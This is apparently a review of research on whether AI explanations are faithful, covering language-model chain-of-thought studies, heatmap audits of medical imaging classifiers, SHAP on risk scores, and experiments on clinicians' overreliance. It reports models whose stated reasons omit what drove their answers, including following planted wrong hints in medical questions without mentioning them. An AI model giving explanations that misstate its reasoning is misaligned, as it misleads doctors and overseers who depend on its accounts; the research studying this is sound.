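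Five other language models served as observers. Each saw the first question and the tested model's answer and predicted its answer to the second question, once without the explanation and once with it. Since some answers are easy to predict anyway, Mayne and colleagues divided the improvement in accuracy by the largest improvement possible:

$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

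The normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement in observers' accuracy that explanations achieve. If explanations raise accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, for example, they achieve 9 of the 30 possible points, an NSG of 30 percent. Explanations from all 18 models helped, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, an NSG of 11 to 37 percent. The result held with different observers and when observers read chains of thought instead of explanations meant for users.

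An observer might learn from a model's explanation only how any sensible model would treat the question. To test this, Mayne and colleagues had other models explain the same answers. The tested model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its behaviour than those written by other models, even stronger ones. This is good evidence that the explanations contain information specific to the model that wrote them.

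Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led all five observers to the wrong prediction. For the strongest models the rate was about 7 percent. In one dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the genders were reversed, it chose to swerve. Such failures did not usually involve protected characteristics. In the income task, changes in education and occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changes in sex, race and age did not. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing complicated criteria and were not hiding social bias.

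An explanation can pass a test of whether it predicts a model's answers and still misdescribe how the model computes them. An observer who believed Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it uses schoolbook addition would correctly predict its answer of 95 for 36 + 59, and its answer to every other sum it gets right, but would be wrong about how it calculates them. Conversely, a correct list of thousands of features and their effects might be too long for anyone to use for prediction.

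An explanation that correctly predicts the model's answers may be enough for a doctor who wants to know how the model would judge a similar patient. An engineer who wants to repair the model, or to know what it will do with a kind of patient nobody has tested, needs to know how it computes its answers. Two explanations can predict the same answers on ordinary inputs and different answers on unusual ones. Mayne and colleagues took their related questions from the same data as the originals, so their results may not hold for unusual inputs.

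Barez and colleagues apply the stricter standard, under which an explanation is faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they guide the decision, even if it omits some internal steps. They conclude that a chain of thought is not a sufficient explanation unless researchers verify it by other means. In their sample of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, 21.7 percent relied on the text as an account of the model's computation. The share was 14 of 35 among medical papers and 14 of 37 among papers on autonomous systems. GPT-4o classified the papers from excerpts, with further checks in these two fields.

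The two papers are compatible, because an explanation can improve an observer's predictions and still omit an important factor. Even the best explanations in Mayne and colleagues' test achieved just over a third of the possible improvement. Barez and colleagues accept that chains of thought are useful for communication and for detecting misbehaviour, especially on tasks so hard that the model has to write out its steps. They see language models designed to be interpretable as one way to close the gap between the reasons a model states and what it computes.

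### Reasons for medical answers

Mayne and colleagues illustrate how an explanation can omit a reason, using two patients whose records differ only in age. The model gives different answers about heart disease for the two, so a faithful explanation should mention age. The following example uses invented numbers to show how to measure this. Suppose a model assesses a 45-year-old man with chest pain and a flat ST segment (part of the heart's electrical trace) 50 times and diagnoses heart disease in 15 of those runs. Researchers then change one detail at a time and run the model another 50 times for each change.

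| Change to the record | Diagnoses of heart disease, before and after | Effect on the answers | Explanations that mention the detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age from 45 to 65 | 15, then 40 | 0.53 | 0% |
| ST segment from flat to normal | 15, then 12 | 0.01 | 100% |

The third column uses Matton and colleagues' measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers after the change, $P'$, and before it, $P$:

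$$\sum_y P'(y)\ln\frac{P'(y)}{P(y)}.$$

For age this is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.7), or 0.53. Changing the age changes the model's usual diagnosis from no heart disease to heart disease, but its explanations cite only the ST segment. A doctor who reads them would expect a 65-year-old with the same trace to get the same diagnosis as the 45-year-old, and would look for an error in the wrong part of the record.

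Matton and colleagues found a real omission of this kind in a question about treatment. A 19-year-old woman collapses at cheerleading practice, arrives alert and oriented, denies being underweight, and refuses fluids and meals. The model has to choose a long-term treatment. Of all the details, her mental status on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers when removed (0.32), but it never appeared in the model's explanations. Her vital signs (0.07) always appeared, and her refusal of treatment (0.10) nearly always did.

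A model's score is the correlation between each detail's effect on the model's answers and how often its explanations present that detail as influential. A perfect correlation scores 1. On 30 medical exam questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. The uncertainty intervals overlap widely, so the study does not show which model was best, but all three models' explanations were only moderately or weakly related to what affected their answers. GPT-4o, which edited the questions, sometimes made mistakes, and the method cannot always separate the effects of details that occur together.

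Newer models remain easy to mislead. Afolabi and colleagues added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to 100 medical questions. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT-5 chose the hinted option 74 percent of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85 percent. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases and the other two almost never did. This omission is most dangerous when the user may not know about the suggestion, for example because it comes from an earlier doctor's note in a long record.

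Afolabi and colleagues also asked each model to quote the part of the question that each reasoning step relied on, and then blacked out one quotation at a time. Only about 10 percent of these deletions changed the answer. The researchers report that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong, and take this as likely evidence of unfaithful reasoning. But the correction rate is based on only 8 to 14 wrong answers per model, and average accuracy still fell slightly after the deletions.

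A larger study, *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026), tested six models on 150 medical questions. Each model cited clinical concepts as reasons for its answer, and the researchers removed those concepts from the question one at a time. Removing a cited concept changed the answer in 23.3 percent of cases. One question described a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single great vessel leaving the heart. GPT-4o-mini diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and cited the facial features, the heart defect and the mother's substance use, among other reasons. Removing the heart defect changed the answer, but removing the facial features or the mother's substance use did not.

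A reason can matter even if removing it doesn't change the answer. The earlier model returned a high risk for fever, cough or both, so removing one symptom from a patient with both would not change the result. This may partly explain why Bolla and colleagues found a lower score for correct answers (0.21) than for incorrect ones (0.40), since easy cases often contain several signs that point to the same diagnosis.

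Some answers may also change because they are unstable, not because the missing concept matters. In the newborn's case, one of three paraphrases that kept all the clinical details also changed GPT-4o-mini's answer. Across the study, the more consistently a model answered a question when asked repeatedly, the fewer of its cited concepts changed the answer when removed. Bolla and colleagues suspect that the models use stable shortcuts, but a firm answer supported by several good reasons would produce the same pattern. Removing two or more signs together would help distinguish these explanations.

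## Audits of explanations in medical imaging and patient records

Researchers can test a heatmap by measuring whether it covers a radiologist's outline of the disease on the image. If the heatmap misses the disease, it may be misdescribing a network that does rely on the diseased tissue, or it may be accurately showing that the network relies on something else, such as a marker in the corner of the X-ray.

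Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) point out in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* that a poor match between heatmap and disease doesn't show whether the model or the heatmap is at fault. Their "nightmare scenario" is that people reject a sound model because of a bad map. A good match is not conclusive either, since an unfaithful method can mark the disease just by highlighting bright or sharply outlined areas.

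| | Faithful map | Unfaithful map |
|---|---|---|
| Model relies on the disease | Marks the disease | May miss the disease |
| Model relies on something elsewhere in the image | Misses the disease | May mark the disease anyway |

A map's agreement with a radiologist therefore measures its plausibility. To learn whether the map or the model is wrong, researchers have to change the model's weights, the image, or the hospital that supplies the images, and observe the effect.

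Recent papers still differ on whether a plausible heatmap shows what a model bases its decisions on. In *ViTCNN*, a March 2026 paper on cervical and breast images, an expert confirmed that some of the heatmaps matched known signs of disease. The paper concludes from this that the model bases its decisions on clinically meaningful regions. *An Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Musculoskeletal Abnormality Detection*, from October 2026, rejects that inference because a heatmap can also highlight normal anatomy or an artefact that correlates with the label. In *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray paper from May 2026, clinicians gave 100 heatmaps a mean plausibility rating of 4.39 out of 5. All 100 came from images that the network had classified correctly, so the rating does not show whether the heatmaps would help anyone notice a mistake.

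### Heatmaps compared with radiologists' outlines

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight saliency methods on two public sets of chest X-rays. One set had outlines of pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall), and the other had boxes drawn around pneumonia. They treated each pixel's value in the heatmap as a guess about whether the pixel was diseased, and scored the maps by the area under the precision-recall curve. The score is high if a map covers the disease without marking healthy tissue, and a perfect map scores 1.

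They also scored a map that used no network. It was the average of all the outlines or boxes in the training and validation data, so it was identical for every patient.

| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Same average map for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Worst saliency method (smoothed Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |

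For pneumonia, only XRAI did better than the average map. Much of a heatmap's apparent success may therefore come from marking the part of the chest where the disease usually appears.

Arun and colleagues then randomised the network's weights, as Adebayo and colleagues had done with photographs. XRAI had located disease best, but its maps changed too little to pass on either set of X-rays, which suggests a fault in the maps. XRAI assigns importance to whole regions, and the image alone may determine much of their shape. Guided Backpropagation passed, although it had failed on photographs. All eight methods failed at least one of the study's tests.

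One of those tests is harder to interpret. Arun and colleagues trained two networks of the same design from different random starts and compared their heatmaps using SSIM, a similarity index on which identical images score 1. For pneumothorax, XRAI's maps scored 0.643 and SmoothGrad's 0.176. The researchers count low similarity against a method, but the two networks may have learned to use different parts of the image, in which case faithful maps should differ.

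Saporta and colleagues compared seven methods with radiologists on ten findings. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group drew outlines of their own, which gave a human score to compare with. The main measure was intersection over union,

$$\mathrm{IoU}(X,A)=\frac{|X\cap A|}{|X\cup A|},$$

where $X$ is the area that the heatmap marks and $A$ is the reference outline. The second measure, the hit rate, counts how often the heatmap's highest pixel falls inside the outline. The two can disagree. In one X-ray with fluid around the lung, the overlap was only 0.078 but the highest pixel was a hit.

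Grad-CAM did best of the seven methods, but on average it scored 26.6 percent lower than the radiologists on overlap with the reference and 29.4 percent lower on hit rate. For lung lesions, its overlap was 76.2 percent lower. Its overlap was higher than the radiologists' on two findings, collapsed lung tissue and consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material).

The network detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.969 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the heatmap's highest pixel fell on the device only 36 percent of the time. It is hard to tell whether this mismatch comes from the network or the heatmap. The network might recognise devices from something that accompanies them, such as the way staff position very ill patients. But the heatmap might also be too coarse. Saporta and colleagues note that Grad-CAM's grid has 14 ×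 14 cells, while the X-rays are usually about 2,000 pixels wide, so one cell covers roughly 143 × 143 pixels. A thin tube cannot stand out on such a grid even if the network relies only on the tube.

Across all the findings, Grad-CAM did worse on small, elongated or irregular shapes. The method is probably part of the cause, because a coarse grid would produce this pattern. A network that relies on the surroundings of small findings would also produce it.

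### Three-dimensional scans and photographs of the eye

A CT or MRI scan is a stack of slices, so a heatmap can mark the wrong slice as well as the wrong place within a slice. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues (2025) compared Grad-CAM maps from a three-dimensional convolutional network with maps from their own model, which processes each slice separately and combines the slices with a transformer. The model's maps show the transformer's attention weights, which determine how much information it takes from each slice and each patch within a slice. A radiologist with five years of experience, who did not know which system had made which map, judged 50 maps per system for each type of scan.

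| Scan | Right slice: Grad-CAM | Right slice: attention | Lesion's core: Grad-CAM | Lesion's core: attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast MRI | 23 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 26 of 50 |
| Chest CT | 14 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| Knee MRI | 0 of 50 | 47 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| All | 37 of 150 | 136 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 57 of 150 |

The comparison changed both the network and the method of making maps, so it cannot show which caused the improvement. On knee scans, the convolutional network was also much less accurate than the other network, with an AUROC of 0.69 against 0.85, and some of its maps may accurately reflect that it had not learned to find torn cartilage. On breast scans, the two networks had similar AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.94, yet Grad-CAM never marked the core of a tumour. Such a small difference in accuracy can hardly explain this, though the two networks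 may still rely on different parts of a scan.

Attention weights need testing as well. They show where the transformer takes information from, but a slice with a large weight may contribute little to the diagnosis. Blanking out the slices with large weights and rerunning the network would show whether the diagnosis depends on them.

Even specialists can't outline a single spot that shows glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. They examine the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The disease enlarges a hollow in the disc and thins the rim around it, usually starting at the top and bottom of the side nearer the temple. Sigut, Fumero and colleagues (2023), in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, therefore divided the disc into six sectors and treated everything outside it as a seventh, the background. They trained 20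 networks and counted how often each sector contained the largest share of a heatmap's strongest pixels. They dropped two of the nine saliency methods because the maps these produced changed too little after the networks were retrained with half the labels randomised.

| Source of images | Balanced accuracy | Leading sectors when the network predicted glaucoma |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own data | 0.87–0.97 | Temple side 23%, lower temple side 17% |
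| REFUGE | 0.85–0.89 | Background 24%, temple side 22% |
| DRISHTI-GS1 | 0.79–0.85 | Temple side 26%, nose side 22% |
| G1020 | 0.50–0.53 | Background 28%, temple side 25% |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of diseased eyes and the share of healthy eyes that a network classifies correctly, so 0.5 is chance. On the researchers' own images, the leading sectors roughly agreed with medical criteria. But the temple side led almost as often for eyes that the networks called healthy as for eyes they called diseased, and only the lower temple side clearly distinguished the two groups. Sigut and colleagues report that the agreement with medical criteria disappeared on the other three datasets.

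The networks performed no better than chance on G1020, so odd heatmaps there may accurately reflect a failing model. That does not explain the odd heatmaps on REFUGE, where the networks still did well. Sigut and colleagues suggest that the background may contain real signs of glaucoma, such as changes in the layer of nerve fibres around the disc. If so, a map that departs from medical criteria could accurately describe a model that uses valid evidence. The scoring may also contribute, because it does not correct for a sector's size, and a large background collects more pixels even from a map of random dots.

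### Overlap and faithfulness in pathology

Costa da Silva (2026), in *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, scored the same heatmaps for plausibility and faithfulness. The heatmaps were for three networks trained on microscope images of small tissue patches to detect breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. Pathologists had outlined the cancer in 2,847 of the patches. To estimate faithfulness, Costa da Silva replaced pixels with the image's average value, starting with those the explanation method ranked highest, and measured the average fall in the network's probability of cancer over 100 steps.

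| Method | Overlap with pathologists (IoU, best network) | Average fall in probability | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| LIME, averaged over three ways of dividing the image | 0.49 | 0.53 | 31.7 |
| SHAP | 0.46 | 0.61 | 14.2 |
| LIME on square grids | 0.44 | 0.49 | 8.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

The maps from Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights each cell of the grid separately, best matched the pathologists' judgments, but SHAP best identified the pixels that affected the output. A hospital that chose its method by asking pathologists which maps looked right would not have chosen the one that scored highest for faithfulness. The gap between the two methods is modest, however, and the faithfulness score depends on how the network responds to partly erased tissue, which was not in its training data.

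The regions marked by the different methods partly overlapped. Costa da Silva measured the overlap between pairs of methods with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. The values ranged from 0.52, for Grad-CAM and LIME on grids, to 0.71, for Grad-CAM++ and averaged LIME. He suggests pathologists could treat regions marked by at least two of the three most similar methods as high-confidence. But the fever-and-cough models showed that methods can agree because they all miss the same thing.

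Costa da Silva also found that more accurate networks' maps overlapped better with the outlines (rank correlation 0.81), and took this as indirect evidence that the networks had learned real signs of cancer. The correlation covers 15 combinations of method and network, but only three networks and therefore three levels of accuracy. The comparison also left out patches that a network had misclassified.

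The paper also reports that when cancer filled a whole patch, LIME's explanations were weak everywhere. Covering any one region left plenty of cancer in view, so the network's output barely changed. The network was not wrong, and LIME's map was correct in showing that no single region mattered, but a pathologist could take the pale map to mean that the network had found little cancer.

### How an audit found shortcuts in COVID-19 detectors

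Early in the pandemic, many papers reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected that the training data made this too easy. X-rays of COVID-19 patients often came from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another. In such data, any difference between the collections, such as the style of lettering on the images, predicts the diagnosis perfectly. They call this worst-case confounding, and the usual statistical corrections cannot remove it because the data contain no exceptions.

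Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays* reports that the researchers first rebuilt the detectors by designing one network that represented dozens of published ones. They then varied it slightly and eventually audited hundreds of models. They trained the networks on data assembled the same way as in the published work.

The next test used images from other hospitals. According to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), the networks stayed accurate on unused images from the original data, but their performance fell sharply on images from a second source. This was strong evidence of a shortcut, but it did not show what the shortcut was, because a new hospital differs in its scanners, patients and practices all at once.

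The researchers then used saliency maps to see where the networks responded. Besides the lungs, the maps highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, the corners of the image and the diaphragm. This suggested that the networks were relying on text and the patient's position.

Finally, they used generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images, to alter X-rays from one group so that they resembled those from the other. Comparing the original and altered X-rays shows which properties changed, and running the detector on both shows whether its output changes. A heatmap that marks the edge of the diaphragm doesn't show whether the detector responds to the edge's height, sharpness or brightness.

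Altering an image can show which of the regions marked on a heatmap affects the output most. In an invented example, a detector returns 0.9 for an X-ray with a cloudy lung and a letter in the corner, and the heatmap marks both. An auditor erases the letter, and the output falls to 0.3. The auditor then restores the letter and clears the lung, and the output is 0.85. The detector relies mainly on the letter, but a radiologist who saw the heatmap might have accepted the lung as the reason and dismissed the letter as noise.

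Saliency maps alone would also not have shown how large the fault was. In the experiments with planted hospital tags, maps marked the tag even when the network ignored it, so marked letters on a few X-rays are weak evidence that the network relies on them. The drop in performance at the other hospitals showed that the shortcuts mattered. Janizek adds that a detector may seem to behave well on a few X-rays, and that the problems become clear only over many.

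Some shortcuts have no suspicious location. DeGrave gives the example of a system that infers from an X-ray that a patient is old and raises the probability of COVID-19 because the disease was more common in older patients. Signs of age are spread over the bones and soft tissue of the chest, so a heatmap of them could look reasonable, and a doctor could wrongly assume that the prediction was based on the lungs.

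The researchers also trained networks on the second dataset, whose images came from a single region and so seemed less likely to contain such differences. These networks also lost accuracy on outside images. Testing a network at another hospital would still not reveal a shortcut that works at both hospitals, such as relying on the posture of very ill patients.

DeGrave thought hospitals had probably not used such detectors widely for diagnosis. At least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether doctors used it in patient care or only for research.

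### Generated images and doctors' judgement

Later audits relied mainly on altered images. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) examined five classifiers of skin images. A generative model altered a photograph of a mole so that the classifier's output changed, and dermatologists described the differences. The team found that the classifiers used the mole's pigmentation, as dermatologists do, but also the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. A heatmap could not have located the colour balance, because it affects every pixel.

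Google Research's *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* describes a similar procedure built around a generator called StylEx. The team trains a classifier, freezes it so that it doesn't change during the audit, and then trains the generator. The generator produces images in which one visual attribute changes at a time, and a panel of experts interprets each attribute that affects the classifier. The panel includes social scientists as well as doctors, because an attribute may reflect who received care and how. The team applied the method to classifiers of eye photographs and chest X-rays, including one that predicted patients' race.

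*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) warns that a change in a generated counterfactual image may come from the classifier, from what the generator has learned about how images look, or from the procedure that searches for the change. If melanomas in the generator's training data usually have a reddish background, the generator may add red whenever it makes a mole look more malignant, whether or not the classifier responds to red.

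In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) checked this kind of audit on classifiers whose correct explanation they thought they knew. Their generator has seven controls, one for each sign on a dermatologists' checklist for melanoma. The auditor turns one control from 0 to 1, keeps the other six fixed, and records how the classifier's score changes. The researchers trained some classifiers to detect a single sign, so the matching control should change the score most.

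The audit failed by the rule the researchers had set in advance. One classifier had supposedly learned to detect a blue-white veil, a hazy patch over a mole, but the veil control raised its score by only 1.2, while the controls for blood vessels and pigmentation each raised it by 4.9. The researchers traced the problem to the classifier's training data. Only 41 of 33,126 images had a veil score of at least 0.5, so the groups meant to differ in veil differed much more in blood vessels. The audit probably described what the classifier had learned better than the classifier's makers could. However, the veil control was also poor, because it did not reliably add more veil to the images than the other controls did.

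They then trained 16 new classifiers on pairs of images that differed in one sign and closely matched in the other six. The audit identified the right sign for all 16, while TCAV, which tests for concepts a user defines in advance, identified it for 11. The audit also passed with 12 classifiers whose labels came from a second model, which covered three of the four signs.

As a further check, the researchers trained 18 classifiers on shuffled diagnoses, so the classifiers had nothing medical to learn. These classifiers still showed statistically significant responses to the controls and produced rankings of signs. A significant response is therefore not enough to show that a classifier uses a sign in diagnosis. The useful classifiers differed from the others in the size of their responses relative to the usual spread of each classifier's scores.

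By that standard, real melanoma classifiers respond to pigmentation. Turning up the pigmentation control raised the score of all 15 classifiers trained on one dataset, by 3.12 on average. The score is the logarithm of the odds, so this increase multiplies the odds of melanoma by about 23, raising a probability of 5 percent to 54 percent. The response was about four times as large as in the classifiers trained on shuffled diagnoses. But the control changed the veil more than it changed pigmentation, so the audit does not show that pigmentation caused the whole effect.

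Rahman and colleagues cite earlier work on a certified network whose melanoma scores rose when the skin had a surgeon's pen markings. With the markings, its specificity, the share of harmless moles it correctly cleared, fell from 84.1 to 45.8 percent. Among 1,000 harmless moles, false alarms would rise from 159 to 542.

### SHAP explanations of risk scores from patient records

A patient's record has no outlined lesion to compare with a SHAP explanation of a risk score. Doctors can only judge whether the listed reasons make medical sense, which again measures plausibility. If a reason looks wrong, the fault may be in the model or in the explanation, and the way SHAP fills in values for the features it leaves out can make the two impossible to tell apart.

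Suppose a hospital's nurses order a lactate test, which helps to detect severe infection, for every patient with low blood pressure and nobody else. Half the patients have low blood pressure. One risk score returns 0.6 for low blood pressure and 0.2 otherwise. Another returns 0.6 if the record contains an order for the test and 0.2 if it doesn't, so it relies on a decision by the staff rather than on the patient's body. Both scores average 0.4, so for a patient with low blood pressure, SHAP divides the 0.2 difference between the patient's score and the average among the model's inputs.

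| Score relies on | SHAP fills gaps from | Share of blood pressure | Share of test order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | All patients | 0.2 | 0 |
| Test order | All patients | 0 | 0.2 |
| Blood pressure | Similar patients only | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Test order | Similar patients only | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If SHAP fills in missing feature values using data from all patients, it correctly identifies the feature each score uses. If it uses only patients who match on the known features, it gives both scores the same explanation. A doctor who sees a share of 0.1 for the test order cannot tell whether the error is in the model or the explanation.

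Comparing the patient with a different group can also reverse the sign of a feature's SHAP value. If a score rises by 0.005 for each year of age, age has a SHAP value of +0.10 for a 70-year-old in a hospital where the average patient is 50. On a ward where the average age is 80, the value for the same patient and score is −0.05. Both values are correct, but a doctor who moved between the two places could think the score had changed.

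Retraining a model adds another kind of instability to its explanations. In Caraker and colleagues' tests on breast tumour data, retrained models ranked two correlated features in either order about equally often. If a hospital retrained such a model every year, the original order would survive three updates only about one time in eight, even if the patients and the accuracy stayed the same. This matters most if doctors see only the top-ranked feature.

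Changing the explanation method can also change the main reason given for a score. Sarpong and Commey report disagreement between methods across a range of tasks, but their results do not measure how often this happens with clinical scores. SHAP should do better on scores that simply add points for each finding. It was almost exact for additive models in Carmichael and Scheirer's tests, but a doctor can read the points directly and does not need SHAP.

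Patient records are easier to alter than images. To test the two infection scores, an auditor can delete the lactate test order from a record, leave the blood pressure unchanged, and compute both scores again. The score that relies on the order drops to 0.2, and the other stays at 0.6. A trial at a hospital that orders the lactate test for every patient on admission would reveal the same fault without any editing, because the score that relies on the order would be 0.6 for everyone.

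## Experiments on doctors and drivers who are shown explanations

A doctor usually sees only a risk score and its explanation, and cannot test the score by editing the patient's record as an auditor can. The main argument for showing the explanation is that the doctor will notice when the stated reason makes no medical sense and reject the advice. Experimenters can test this by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it.

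Following a model's advice when it is wrong is called overreliance, and rejecting it when it is right is called underreliance. An explanation that makes people trust all advice more will reduce underreliance and increase overreliance. Its net effect depends on how often the model is right. If the model is right in a share $a$ of cases, the reader's accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy}=a\,p_{\text{right}}+(1-a)\,p_{\text{wrong}},$$

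where $p_{\text{right}}$ and $p_{\text{wrong}}$ are the reader's accuracy on cases where the model is right and wrong. Suppose explanations raise the first from 80 to 90 percent and lower the second from 50 to 30 percent. With a model that is right 90 percent of the time, overall accuracy rises from 77 to 84 percent. With a model that is right 60 percent of the time, it falls from 68 to 66 percent. An experiment that reports only overall accuracy can therefore hide an increase in overreliance.

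Overreliance can be severe even among specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent.

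### Heatmaps from a deliberately biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether heatmaps protect clinicians from being misled by a faulty model. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

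Each participant diagnosed two patients without help and six with a model's estimates. For three of the six, the estimates came from a standard model, and for the other three, from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. A randomly chosen half of the participants also saw heatmaps. Accuracy without help was 73.0 percent, and the table shows how much the models changed it, in percentage points.

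| Model | Estimates only | Estimates and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, heatmaps improved clinicians' accuracy by 2.3 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The experiment cannot rule out that heatmaps help somewhat, but even a gain of 7.2 points would leave clinicians less accurate than they were with no model.

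One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Its heatmap highlighted the bones, whose density changes with age, instead of the lungs. The researchers had meant such faults to be easy to see, and Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice them and stop relying on the model. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. Most of the lost accuracy came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that the patients did not have.

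The clinicians had a broadly accurate explanation, so unfaithfulness does not account for this result. The model did rely on signs of age, and the heatmap correctly highlighted areas outside the lungs. One reason the clinicians did not act on it may be that a highlighted collarbone is hard to interpret. The reader has to work out that the model is estimating age from bone density, and then that age is a poor basis for diagnosing this patient. Radiologists might have done better, since the participants did not specialise in reading images. The experiment was also an online survey, so nobody's health depended on the answers.

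### How the form of an explanation changes reliance

A 2022 experiment compared two types of explanation on chest X-rays. The participants were 220 US physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight cases with advice that appeared to come from an AI tool. The advice was correct in six cases and wrong in two. Some physicians saw boxes around the regions that supposedly led to the advice. Others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease to compare with the patient's.

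| Advice | Accuracy with boxes | Accuracy with a comparison image |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The boxes clearly improved accuracy when the advice was correct. The small difference on wrong advice could easily be chance, partly because each physician saw only two such cases. With advice correct in six cases and wrong in two, as in the experiment, the formula above gives an overall accuracy of 75.5 percent with boxes and 70.5 percent with comparison images.

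The physicians also agreed with the advice more readily and faster when it came with boxes. This happened whether the advice was right or wrong, so the researchers describe it as reliance without verification. The physicians did not rate advice with boxes as clearly more useful, which suggests they were unaware of the effect. Everyone in the experiment saw some explanation, so the results cannot show whether either type was better than none.

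In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), physicians saw one correct and one incorrect diagnosis with each type of explanation. Across all types, they trusted about half of the incorrect diagnoses. Heatmaps led to the most false diagnoses. With the best format, a box with a written report, physicians still made a false diagnosis 32 percent of the time and a partly false one 20 percent of the time. With so few cases for each format, some of the difference between formats may come from the difficulty of particular X-rays.

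The format of a written explanation also affects how accurately doctors diagnose. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned explanation formats to radiologists and collected 2,020 assessments of patient cases. Step-by-step reasoning produced the best diagnoses and more appropriate reliance on the model, according to the summary in *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*. A list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors know well, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Step-by-step text may help because a doctor can check each step against the image. It can help in this way even if the steps don't match the model's computation, and the hint tests described earlier show that the steps sometimes leave out what determined the answer.

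*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) studied decision switching, in which people change a diagnosis after seeing an AI's output. Forty radiographers and 54 students judged whether X-rays of arms and hands showed an abnormality, first on their own, then after seeing a heatmap, and again after seeing the AI's diagnosis and its percentage confidence. The AI had done well on its original test data but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the experiment.

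The feedback improved accuracy except when the AI was wrong or when students looked at images that contained an abnormality. The first exception matters most for safety, because the heatmap was supposed to let users see whether the AI had used the right part of the image. Participants' trust in the AI fell during the study. That was sensible given how poor the model was, but each person saw only three examinations, too few to learn when the model fails.

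### Favourable results and what they compare

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* provides the clearest evidence that explanations help doctors. Radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays with help from either a black-box AI or an explainable one. Their mean balanced accuracy was 79.1 percent with the black-box AI and 83.8 percent with the explainable one, a difference of 4.7 points (95 percent confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). Because both groups had help from an AI, the difference measures what the explanations added.

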